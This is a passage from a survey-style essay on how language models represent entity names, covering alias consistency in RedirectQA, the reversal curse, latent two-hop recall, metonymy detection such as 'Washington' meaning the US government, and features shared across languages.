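Two names can also share a neuron without referring to the same entity. In the researchers' full list for Qwen2.5-7B, "Troy" shares a neuron with "Helen of Troy", and "Madrid" shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" also share one, which is easier to defend. Each pair ends in the same word, and the researchers read the neurons at the last token, so these neurons may be responding partly to the word, although "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons. Someone who used the Madrid neuron to look for bias towards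 the city could be measuring the model's attitude to the football club.

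## Whether a fact can be recalled under every name

In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in missing words. When they replaced "the U.S." with "America" in a prompt about the country's capital, the model's answer changed from "Washington" to "Chicago".

They then collected up to five names for each subject in a standard set of facts, and measured how often a prediction stayed the same when the name varied. The average was below 40% for all four models they tested, including GPT-2. This measure counts any change, even between two wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model recalls a fact under one name but not another. For example, BERT-large gave the birthplace of "Einstein" as Berlin and that of "Albert Einstein" as Vienna, but he was born in Ulm.

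### Changing only the name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* addresses this with RedirectQA, a dataset that keeps the fact fixed and changes only the name. The names come from Wikipedia redirects, pages that forward a reader from one title to another, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, such as initialism, birth name or misspelling. Some redirects don't name the subject of the article they lead to (a book's title may lead to its author's article), so the researchers selected 33 types that do. They also dropped any redirect that matched the main label of another entity.

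RedirectQA has 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as a person's occupation or birthplace. Each fact appears once with the canonical name and at least once with another name, which makes 30,560 combinations of fact and name. Each combination has a question in two wordings. The researchers tested 13 models. Ten have public training data and range from 400 million to 32 billion parameters. The other three are Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Every model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

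Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. An alias can also work better than the title of a person's Wikipedia article. The model gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly gave soccer for "Pepillo II", another name for the same man.

A smaller pilot version of the dataset, which Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, tested on Pythia-12B, shows how much the type of name matters:

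| Type of other name | Correct under it when the canonical name worked | Correct under it when the canonical name failed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 84% | 6% |
| Common errors | 71% | 4% |
| Aliases and abbreviations | 69% | 6% |

The 71% for common errors comes from only 181 pairs, so it isn't clearly different from the 69% for aliases. The full study found much the same order across its 13 models. They were most consistent on spelling variants, least consistent on aliases and abbreviations, and generally in between on errors. Consistency was especially low for initialisms such as "NYT" and higher for long versions of a name. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, but none was fully consistent.

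An overall consistency figure can understate how often a model loses a fact when the name changes, because pairs where the model is wrong under both names count as consistent. In a separate check on 14,489 pairs of names, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of cases, and wrong under both in almost half. Among the pairs where it was right under the canonical name, it was wrong under the other name 40% of the time.

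Some of these failures may come from ambiguity. RedirectQA includes 977 bare surnames and 395 given names, which could reasonably refer to someone else. Guessing also affects the results. Pythia-12B correctly gave baseball as Carl Pavano's sport but gave ice hockey for "Karl Pavano", which looks like a guess based on the name. A guess can also be right by luck. The model called the musician George Clanton a boxer but gave "singer" for his stage name, "Mirror Kisses", which sounds like a musical act.

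### What the frequency of a name adds

A model could store "is a DJ" separately under "David Guetta", "Guetta" and "Jack Back". If so, its recall of the fact under each name should depend on how often that name occurs in the training texts. To test this, the researchers used a program to identify which entity each mention refers to in the training texts of the ten models whose training data is public. An entity's frequency is its number of mentions under any name, and a name's frequency is how many of those mentions use exactly that name. After the researchers removed cases where either count was zero, about 4,300 combinations of fact and name remained for each set of training texts.

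Frequent entities tend to have frequent names, so the two counts need separating. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related once a third has been taken into account. For name frequency N and accuracy A, with entity frequency E taken into account, it is

ρ(N, A | E) = (ρ_NA − ρ_NE · ρ_EA) / √[(1 − ρ_NE²)(1 − ρ_EA²)],

where ρ_NA is the ordinary correlation between N and A, and so on. The frequencies are logarithms.

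For Pythia-12B and canonical names, accuracy correlates at 0.244 with entity frequency and at 0.197 with name frequency. The published results imply that the two frequencies correlate at about 0.83. If name frequency correlated with accuracy only because it tracks entity frequency, that correlation would be about 0.83 × 0.244, or 0.20. The observed value is almost the same, so the partial correlation between name frequency and accuracy, controlling for entity frequency, is close to zero.

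| Model | Names in the questions | Entity frequency, given name frequency | Name frequency, given entity frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Other | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Canonical | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Other | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The result for canonical names holds in all ten models. The partial correlation is between 0.10 and 0.20 for entity frequency, and between −0.08 and 0.01 for name frequency. This counts against the idea that the model stores a separate copy of each fact for each name. If it did, only the frequency of "David Guetta" would matter for questions that use that name, and mentions of "Guetta" or "Jack Back" would not help it answer them, but mentions under other names do seem to help.

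The evidence is weak, however. A partial correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Mentions under other names could also help even if the model stored facts separately for each name. An article that uses "Guetta" twenty times usually introduces him as "David Guetta" first, so the model could attach everything in the article to the full name. Errors in the counts could produce a similar correlation, because if the program misses some uses of a name, the entity's total may be a better guide to that name's true frequency.

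For the other names, entity frequency and name frequency usually both matter. This makes sense if the names share the same facts but the model has to learn to connect each name to them. The model has normally learned this connection well for the canonical name, but may not have for a rare alias. Very rare names don't explain the whole pattern. Among names with more than ten mentions, entity frequency still mattered in every model, but name frequency had a clear independent effect only in the OLMo 2 models.

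### One shared record or two linked ones

There are two main explanations for why an alias works only some of the time. One is that the model has a single record of David Guetta, and its early layers turn his various names into similar hidden states that lead to that record. The clustering of aliases in early layers fits this explanation. An alias would fail when the model hadn't learned to turn it into one of those states.

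The other explanation is that the model has separate records for "Jack Back" and "David Guetta", joined by a stored fact, "Jack Back is David Guetta". To recall Jack Back's occupation, the model would then need two steps, first from the alias to Guetta and then from Guetta to "DJ". It would fail to recall the occupation from the alias if it lacked the linking fact or couldn't use it in time.

The frequency results for canonical names favour a shared record. If the model linked "Jack Back" to "David Guetta" only when answering, mentions of "Jack Back" wouldn't strengthen the record for "David Guetta". But the point about articles that introduce him by his full name applies here too.

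A model that has a fact linking two names might also be able to confirm that fact. To test this, the researchers asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair, they made two false ones by changing a letter or substituting a similar entity. The model answered correctly for 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. This averages to 52.2%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

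This result probably reflects how an untuned model handles yes-or-no questions more than what it has learned about names, so it is weaker evidence against linked records than it seems. Pythia-12B answered yes to 33% of true pairs and 29% of false ones, so it mostly answered no whether or not the pair was true. It also confirmed only 30.5% of the spelling variants, compared with 38.6% of the aliases, even though it recalls facts best under spelling variants.

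### Links that work in one direction

If aliases depend on stored links, the direction of the link could matter. A language model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" from its training texts often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Texts about Guetta may mostly give his main name first, as in "David Guetta, also known as Jack Back". A model could then learn to get from Guetta to the alias but not from the alias to Guetta, which is the direction needed to answer a question about Jack Back.

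Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the curse to a failure to connect an entity's representations in different roles. They trained small models on invented facts in which each entity had its own single symbol instead of a name. The training data contained each fact in both directions for some entities but in only one direction for others, and the researchers tested the models on the missing direction. Models with 1 to 18 layers all learned to reverse facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

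To read an ordinary name, a model has to assemble the entity from the name's tokens in its lower layers, and to write the name, it has to prepare those tokens in its upper layers. Wang and Sun argue that nothing forces these two representations to match. If so, even "one shared record" is too simple. "America" and "the United States" could lead to the same record when they appear in a question, while the model uses something else to produce either name as an answer.

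Training can reduce the reversal curse, apparently without making the model store both directions of a fact together. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3 4B to restore words hidden in a passage. This raised its accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45%. Accuracy was zero when the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for. The activations inside the model's MLPs remained far apart for the two directions of each fact, and a probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The researchers concluded that the model had probably stored each direction separately.

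The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers took the activations at the point where the model produces its answer, and the two directions have different answers. Some distance between the activations is therefore expected even if both directions draw on one record. Still, the result is a reason for caution in work on aliases, because a model trained to answer correctly under "Jack Back" may simply have acquired a second copy of the facts.

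### Recalling two facts at once

The linked explanation also requires the model to combine two facts without writing anything down. Models can do this, but not reliably. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested models with reasoning switched off on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", using only questions for which the model knew each fact separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of these two-step questions correctly from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names, they answered every question correctly.

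Newer models are better at answering two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of a harder set of these questions and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as meaningless filler raised Gemini's score to 60%. Most of the questions use a number to link the two steps, such as an element's atomic number, so the scores may not apply when the link is a name.

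A model's ability to use a linking fact depends heavily on how it learned that fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fail to combine two newly taught facts but can succeed when they already knew one of them. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used further training to teach three models with seven or eight billion parameters facts such as a person's new citizenship. The models could repeat the new fact 97–100% of the time, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. They were right 51–55% of the time on the same kind of question about facts they already knew.

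The cause was the hidden state at the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Training had not moved this state any closer to the new country. When Shi replaced it with the original model's state for the new country's name, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. In separate tests on that model, inserting the right entity worked at layers 2 to 10 of 28 but failed at late layers.

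The same constraint would presumably apply to a link from "Jack Back" to "David Guetta". To be useful, the link would have to make the hidden state at the alias resemble Guetta's before the later layers look up his occupation. A link that works this early would be hard to distinguish from a shared record. Greenblatt had a similar problem when choosing questions, and left out phrases such as "17th US president" because they appear so often in training data that models can convert them to "Andrew Johnson" almost as if they were names.

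So the same model may well use both methods. "America" is common enough for the early layers to convert directly, while "Jack Back" may depend on a fact that the model retrieves too late or not at all. Pythia-12B's 69% success rate on aliases doesn't show which method it uses. The rate is somewhat higher than Shi's 51–55% for two-step questions, but many aliases share words with the canonical name, and some correct answers are guesses.

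### Whether written reasoning closes the gap

Written reasoning should help with linked records, because a model that writes "Jack Back is a pseudonym of David Guetta" has turned a two-step question into two simple ones. The RedirectQA experiments don't test this. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but it varied the wording and direction of the questions rather than the entities' names.

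A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears. By this standard, the leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts. A fact counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. The leading models failed this test on 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and on 11–12% with reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

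Reasoning also nearly removed the reversal curse in GPT-5. Without reasoning, the model recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning shrank this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions there was little or no gap even without reasoning, so the model could recognize answers that it couldn't produce. The same may be true of aliases. A model that fails on "What is Jack Back's occupation?" might still pick David Guetta from a list when asked who has used that name.

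These results make it likely that reasoning repairs many alias failures, but they don't show how many. Such repairs would also complicate an audit. A model might work out that Jack Back is David Guetta only in its written reasoning. The hidden states at "Jack Back" in the question would then not resemble those for Guetta, and an auditor who examined only the question would find no sign of him, even though the model's answer depended on who he is.

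## Metonymy: when "Washington" means a government

"Jack Back" always means David Guetta, so a model that learns the connection once can use it in every sentence. But the meaning of "Washington" depends on the sentence, so the model has to work it out from the surrounding words.

| Sentence | What "Washington" means | Effect of writing "the United States" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Washington recalled its ambassador. | The US government | The meaning stays the same |
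| Washington lies on the Potomac. | The capital city | The sentence becomes false |
| Washington grows more apples than Oregon. | The state | The sentence makes a different claim |
| Washington lost to Dallas on Sunday. | A sports team | The sentence makes a different claim |
| Washington crossed the Delaware in 1776. | The first president | The sentence becomes nonsense |

Only some of these meanings are metonymic. Mathews and Strube (2021), in *Impact of Target Word and Context on End-to-End Metonymy Detection*, count Barcelona and FC Barcelona as a metonymic pair because the club is based in the city. Paris the city and Paris the figure from Greek myth only share a name, as do the two Georgias in the clustering experiment. By this standard, "Washington" is a metonym when it means the government or the team, but not when it means the state or the president.

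Metonyms also follow general patterns, unlike aliases such as "Jack Back" for David Guetta. Moscow, Beijing and Canberra can each stand for the government based there. A model that had learned this pattern could understand "Ouagadougou recalled its ambassador" without having seen the name of Burkina Faso's capital used this way.

A country's own name can change meaning in the same way. "Australia" means the land in "Australia is mostly desert", the government in "Australia signed the treaty" and a team in "Australia beat Canada". The canonical name is itself ambiguous, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by searching only for canonical names.

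A model that fully merged "Washington" with "the United States" would attribute the country's population of about 340 million to the city. It would also mislead an auditor, because praise for Washington's museums would look like praise for the country. Even when "Washington" means the government, the two aren't identical, because the United States has a coastline and 50 states and its government doesn't. The closest match for "Washington" in that sense is "the US government", which a model should connect with the country but keep distinct from it.

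A single mention of a name can refer to both a place and its government, so a model sometimes needs both meanings. Markert and Nissim (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 08*, give the example "they arrived in Nigeria, hitherto a leading critic of", where "Nigeria" is the place the travellers arrive in and presumably also the government that was the critic.

### What counts as a metonym

Markert and Nissim ran a competition in which five teams built programs to recognize metonyms. For place names, they took 1,833 passages containing a country's name from a large collection of British texts. About 20% of the names were not purely literal. Most of these stood for people, such as a government, a population or a team ("England lost in the semi-final"). A few stood for events, as "Vietnam" does when it means the war.

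The programs did poorly. Two of the five teams scored below 79.4%, the accuracy of labelling every name literal, and the best team reached 85.2%. Zhang and Gelernter (2015), in *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms*, report that a simple rule based on whether the name is the subject of its sentence gets 83%. Grammar alone could therefore have achieved much of what the best program did.

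The competition didn't test "Washington", because the researchers labelled only countries. One passage that Zhang and Gelernter reproduce mentions "the Washington policy-making establishment", but its only labelled name is "Britain".

ReLocaR, a 2017 dataset, includes capitals. Gritta, Pilehvar and colleagues, in *Vancouver Welcomes You! Minimalist Location Metonymy Resolution*, collected about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and discarded surplus literal ones until the literal and metonymic classes were equal in size. Their opening example is "Moscow traded gas and aluminium with Beijing". Markert and Nissim had counted "Britain" in "Britain's current account deficit" as literal, on the grounds that a country is a political entity as well as a territory. Gritta and colleagues instead count such cases as metonymic, because a government is an organization and not a place.

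This disagreement affects what a model should represent. A single representation of "Britain" is correct if the name literally means both the territory and the state, but it confuses two things if the state is a separate entity. Other datasets define the distinction differently. *KIND* (2021), a collection of Italian texts with labelled names, treats a place as an organization whenever it performs an action, as in "Germany withdrew from negotiations". People also disagree when they apply a single definition, and Zhang and Gelernter put disagreement among the competition's official annotators at about 15%.

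### Why hiding the name helped

BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a word, improved the scores, but a classifier using it could also memorize how particular names were labeled. If "Vancouver" appears once in the training data, as a metonym, the classifier may label it a metonym everywhere. Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2020), in *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution*, prevented this by replacing the name with "X" in both training and testing, so that the classifier could use only the context. In "X opposed the sanctions", the verb indicates that X stands for something that can oppose, such as a government, whichever place name was masked.

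Hiding the name raised the accuracy of the larger version of BERT from 84.7% to 88.2% on the 2007 data and from 91.3% to 94.4% on ReLocaR. Swapping in random place names during training, which should also discourage memorization, made almost no difference.

The danger of memorization was clearest on WiMCor, which Mathews and Strube (2020) built semi-automatically from Wikipedia. It has 206,000 passages but only 1,029 different names. In the original split, most names appear in both the training and test data, and the smaller BERT scored over 99.5% without masking. When Li and colleagues split the data so that no name appeared in both, it scored 93.6% without masking and 95.4% with the name masked.

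Classifiers trained on one dataset often did badly on another. The masked model scored only 75.2% on ReLocaR after training on the 2007 data, probably in part because the two datasets have different definitions of metonymy. After training on WiMCor, it scored 64.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues also examined 150 errors and attributed 44% to misleading wording or complicated meaning, and 23% to a lack of world knowledge, as in a sentence about "Vietnam" haunting Bill Clinton's campaign.

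In 2021, Mathews and Strube gave a classifier the harder task of finding metonyms without being told which word to check. When the classifier also had to identify the type of metonym, such as a team or an institution, its F1 averaged over types was 0.43 using BERT's embedding of the word itself and 0.61 using only the embeddings of nearby words. BERT had probably processed the whole passage first, so the embeddings of nearby words may have carried some information about the name.

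These results show that context usually reveals whether a name is a metonym, but not that a model represents what the metonym stands for. Mathews and Strube point out that "Barcelona" in a match report could be replaced with any other place name and the sentence would still be about a team. Only the name identifies which team. Similarly, a classifier given "X recalled its ambassador" can label X as a government but can't identify it as the American one, and an auditor needs both facts.

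### What larger models recognize

Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, studied metonymy in common nouns rather than place names. In "The desk called the school police", for example, the desk stands for the people who work at it. They used Llama to suggest pairs of nouns and verbs likely to produce metonyms, then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing those pairs. They had two people label 6,000 of the sentences, about 29% of which were metonymic.

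Asking Llama-3.1 70B directly whether a noun was metonymic worked badly. The researchers got better results by having the model first choose a category for the noun, such as container or location, and then reason through questions written for that category. Repeating this several times and taking the majority answer helped further. A year later, *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) tested four models on generated sentences. The table gives F1 for the metonymic examples in both studies and two older datasets.

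| Dataset | Model and method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ConMeC | Llama-3.1 70B, simple question | 0.54 |
| ConMeC | Llama-3.1 70B, two steps and majority vote | 0.68 |
| ConMeC | GPT-4o, two steps | 0.67 |
| ConMeC | BERT, trained on the task | 0.75 |
| ReLocaR | Llama-3.1 70B, location questions | 0.86 |
| ReLocaR | BERT, trained on the task | 0.90 |
| SemEval-2007 | Llama-3.1 70B, location questions | 0.50 |
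| SemEval-2007 | BERT, trained on the task | 0.61 |
| MetFuse | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 |
| MetFuse | Qwen3-30B | 0.85 |
| MetFuse | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.90 |
| MetFuse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 |

A small model trained on the task still beat a much larger model without that training. But BERT depended on having seen the right kind of metonym, and its F1 on locations fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when its training data left them out.

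Llama's low score on the 2007 data probably reflects the data as much as the model. Fewer than a fifth of the test examples are metonymic, so false positives lower the score considerably. A model that flags shifts from a place to an organization will also tend to flag "Britain's current account deficit", which that dataset labels literal.

High scores on MetFuse should be read more cautiously. The dataset has 1,000 sets of four sentences. Each set starts from a literal sentence about a person or group, such as "The researchers formed a rational statement of his question". The metonymic version replaces "the researchers" with "the laboratory", a third version makes the verb metaphorical ("sculpted"), and a fourth does both. Models must decide whether the noun is metonymic, and the original sentences serve as the literal examples. The literal nouns therefore always name people, while the metonymic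 ones mostly name places or institutions. A model could do well by answering "metonymic" whenever the noun doesn't name a person, without considering how the noun is used in the sentence.

ReLocaR is more relevant to "Washington" because it contains countries and capitals in both literal and metonymic sentences. All of these models are also less capable than the best current ones, so newer models would probably score higher.

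### Saba's objection

Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, argues that researchers overrate language models because they judge them by the text they write. Saba prefers to test a model by asking it questions about a short text. In one example, Australia beats Canada at football, and the model identifies the winner as Australia the country, a geographic location, rather than its national team. In another, a single mention of Barcelona refers to the city that someone visited, the team that beat Real Madrid and the citizens who will vote on independence, but the model takes all three to be the city.

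Such mistakes would matter to someone using a model to turn news reports into a database, since a search for the team's results would miss the match. They are weaker evidence about what the model understands, because a sports reporter filling in a table of results would also write "Australia" while knowing that it meant the team. A better test would be a question whose answer depends on the difference between the team and the place, such as how many players Australia had on the field. A few selected examples also can't show how often a model makes such mistakes.

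The later results contradict the general claim that language models miss metonymy. ReLocaR's definition of a metonym explicitly includes national teams, and Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.86 on its metonymic examples. But a narrower version of the objection still holds. The researchers' questions led Llama step by step to consider a metonym, whereas Saba wanted to know how a model interprets a text without such help. GPT-OSS-20B missed almost half of MetFuse's metonyms even when asked about them directly. A model that correctly answers "metonymic" also hasn't identified what the name refers to. Nobody appears to have rerun Saba's examples on 2026 models.

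### Literal and metonymic readings inside a model

MetFuse contains what seems to be the only published measurement of metonyms inside large language models. Ghosh and Jiang compared each model's vector for the noun in the literal sentence ("researchers") with its vector for the metonym that replaced it ("laboratory"). The average cosine similarity was 0.58 in Llama-3.1 70B, 0.71 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.91 in Qwen3-30B. It rose by 0.01 to 0.02 when the verb was also metaphorical. Ghosh and Jiang interpret this as a sign that a metaphorical verb makes the metonym more explicit.

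The measurement doesn't show that "laboratory" moved towards "researchers", because it includes no literal use for comparison. The two words might be just as similar in a sentence about a laboratory's roof. Comparing models doesn't help either, since some give high similarities to almost any two words.

The effect of the verb is even harder to accept. In Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS, the hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. The noun comes before its verb in most of these sentences, so "the laboratory formed" and "the laboratory sculpted" produce identical hidden states at "laboratory". Unless the researchers fed each sentence to the model twice, the small rise must come from something else, such as changes in wording before the noun. BERT's hidden states also depend on later words, including the verb, but BERT showed the smallest rise, 0.002.

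No probing, patching or sparse-autoencoder study appears to have found the layer at which metonymic and literal readings separate. Li and colleagues' BERT classifiers attended most to the place name in the last four or five layers. However, they had trained those classifiers to recognize metonyms, and attention to a word doesn't show how the model interprets it.

Research on metaphor is further along. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) follows the hidden state of a word such as "shark" in "The lawyer is a shark" from layer to layer. It measures whether the changes are concentrated in a few scales, such as gradual drift or abrupt jumps, or spread over many. Of the measures tested, this one distinguished metaphorical from literal processing most consistently across five model architectures. Applied to "Washington", it might show that the model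 handles the governmental sense differently, but not that the hidden state moved towards the government, because it describes only the pattern of the changes.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examines which meaning a word takes on when it is used metaphorically. It applies the logit lens to a literal and a metaphorical prompt and subtracts one result from the other. For "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy", the literal side at layer 24 gave words for the physical property, while the metaphorical side gave words for a different subject in each case. Adding a direction for the literal sense made the model continue "cold" with "below freezing". "Sharp" and "bright" needed twice the strength, and the model never continued "heavy" in its literal sense of weight.

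Four words are too small a sample to be conclusive, but they suggest that models may not have one general mechanism for distinguishing literal from figurative uses. If metonymy works the same way, an auditor couldn't use a single "metonym" feature to separate literal from figurative mentions of "Washington", "Moscow" and "Hollywood". Metonymy might be more uniform than metaphor, though, because every capital stands for its government in the same way.

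*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) is the closest template for a study of metonyms. It patches hidden states from a prompt with a metaphor into a prompt with a literal sentence, one token and layer at a time, and records how far the model's answer shifts from "literal" to "metaphorical". It also uses distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that swapping only those directions changes the answer. It steers models towards more metaphorical or more literal writing with directions of this kind.

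### An experiment on "Washington"

No published study seems to have measured whether a model's representation of "Washington", when the word means the government, converges on its representation of the US government. Existing tools could measure this.

The experiment would need pairs of sentences in which the clue comes before the name:

- The ambassador is waiting for orders from Washington.
- The passengers are waiting for a train from Washington.

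The model can then identify which meaning applies when it reaches "Washington". Researchers would also write versions of the first sentence that replace "Washington" with "the US government", "the Russian government" and "Moscow". They would need a few hundred such sets, because any one pair differs in more than the meaning of "Washington".

At each layer, they could compute

Δ = [s(W_gov, U) − s(W_gov, R)] − [s(W_city, U) − s(W_city, R)],

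where s is cosine similarity, W_gov and W_city are the hidden states at "Washington" in the two sentences, and U and R are those at the last tokens of "the US government" and "the Russian government". Subtracting the similarity to R removes whatever all governments have in common in a sentence about diplomacy. The second bracket removes the closeness to the US government that the city has simply because it is American. A value of Δ clearly above zero would mean that the governmental sense brings "Washington" closer to the American government in particular. The layer where Δ starts to rise would show where the two readings separate.

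This borrows an idea that Pedinotti and Lenci proposed in 2020 for common nouns. As Ghosh and Jiang describe it in *ConMeC*, "glass" should be more similar to "wine" in "the man sips the glass" than in a sentence where someone grabs the glass. The literal sentence provides the comparison that MetFuse lacks.

Similarity alone wouldn't show that the model uses the representation, so the next step would be patching. The researchers could copy each hidden state over the "X" in two neutral prompts:

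- The report is about X. The person in charge there has the title of
- The report is about X. The currency used there is the

If the two representations have converged, "Washington" from the ambassador sentence should lead to "president" and "dollar", just as "the US government" does. "Washington" from the train sentence should lead to "mayor" and "dollar", and "Moscow" from the ambassador sentence to "president" and "rouble". The first prompt distinguishes a government from a city, and the second one country from another. Another control would copy "Washington" from a sentence with no clue to its meaning, to check whether the model answers "president" by default.

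The researchers should also test whether the result depends on the name. They could use distributed alignment search to learn the directions that separate city from government for Moscow, Beijing and London, then swap the activations along those directions in prompts about "Washington". If the model's output changed from "mayor" to "president", the model would probably have a general rule for capitals. If it didn't, the model may have learned the governmental sense of "Washington" separately, perhaps because American news uses it so often.

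Sentences that begin with the name, such as "Washington denied the report", need separate treatment because the clue to the name's meaning comes after "Washington" and can't affect the hidden state there. The model may store the meaning at the verb or later, and patching the hidden states at those tokens would show whether it does.

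## Concept features shared across languages

In translation, the name changes and the meaning stays the same, which is the reverse of the "Washington" problem. For "the United States" and 美国, a model could have one feature that is active in both languages, or separate English and Chinese features that lead to the same answers. Most of the experiments use common words such as "small" and "lemon" rather than names, but one of the earliest results concerned the Golden Gate Bridge.

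### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, one of which was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers tested the feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every sentence, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It covered both names that translate the words "golden gate", as the Chinese 金門大橋 and the Russian and Vietnamese names do, and the Greek name, which imitates the sound of the English one. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

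The feature also affected what the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but Anthropic reports that it answered that it was the bridge when the feature was amplified.

The test used only six sentences, and Templeton and colleagues call it just a basic check. Most of the sentences also mention San Francisco or California, so the feature may have responded to the description as well as the name. The feature is also weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

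Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations matter most, because they have the most effect on the model's behaviour. An auditor could therefore ignore activations below some threshold, but a threshold chosen on English text might be too high for a language in which the same feature activates more weakly.

The dictionaries also contained features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, which were active on descriptions of the country as well as its name. Anthropic says that features for entities respond to names and descriptions in many languages, though the published examples for Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland are all in English. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a feature into narrower ones. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest. A feature for the United States would presumably split too, and some of the resulting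 features could be specific to one language.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

A feature active in several languages might only represent the topic. To test whether shared features help produce an answer, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a dictionary trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, which let them trace how each active feature influenced later features and, ultimately, the next word.

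The three prompts produced much the same chain of features. Features for smallness were active at the word "small", "petit" or 小, and features for oppositeness were active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features for largeness. Other features represented the language and determined which word for "large" the model wrote. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified diagrams, so the shared features were not equally important in every language.

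The researchers then replaced one set of features at a time. When they swapped the oppositeness features for synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they swapped the smallness features for heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The researchers set the new features in the synonym swap to six times their usual activation, and the swap began to work only at about four times in each language.

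To see whether this holds beyond one kind of question, they took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If A and B are the sets of features active in two versions, the overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If 300 features are active in the English version, 300 in the French and 200 in both, then J, the number of shared features divided by the number active in either version, is 200/400, or 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues calculated J for each layer and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations overlapped little in the first and last layers and much more in the middle.

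Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs with different writing systems. This gives some reason to expect shared features for "the United States" and 美国, but a comparison of two models can't establish how sharing changes with size. The measure also doesn't separate features for a text's topic from features for the entities it names. A paragraph about tariffs and its Chinese translation could activate the same features for trade and government but different features for the country.

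Small open models show a similar pattern. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. They scored each feature with the entropy formula that Sakata and colleagues used for ambiguous names, with pᵢ as the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language i, and scaled the score to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in French scores 0, one active equally often in French and German scores 0.43, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1.

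The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, regardless of how much of the training data was in English. A model trained only on the other four languages had the same curve, so this kind of sharing doesn't depend on English. Models with only four layers didn't have this curve. A high score doesn't show that a feature means the same thing in each language, since a feature for commas would also score high.

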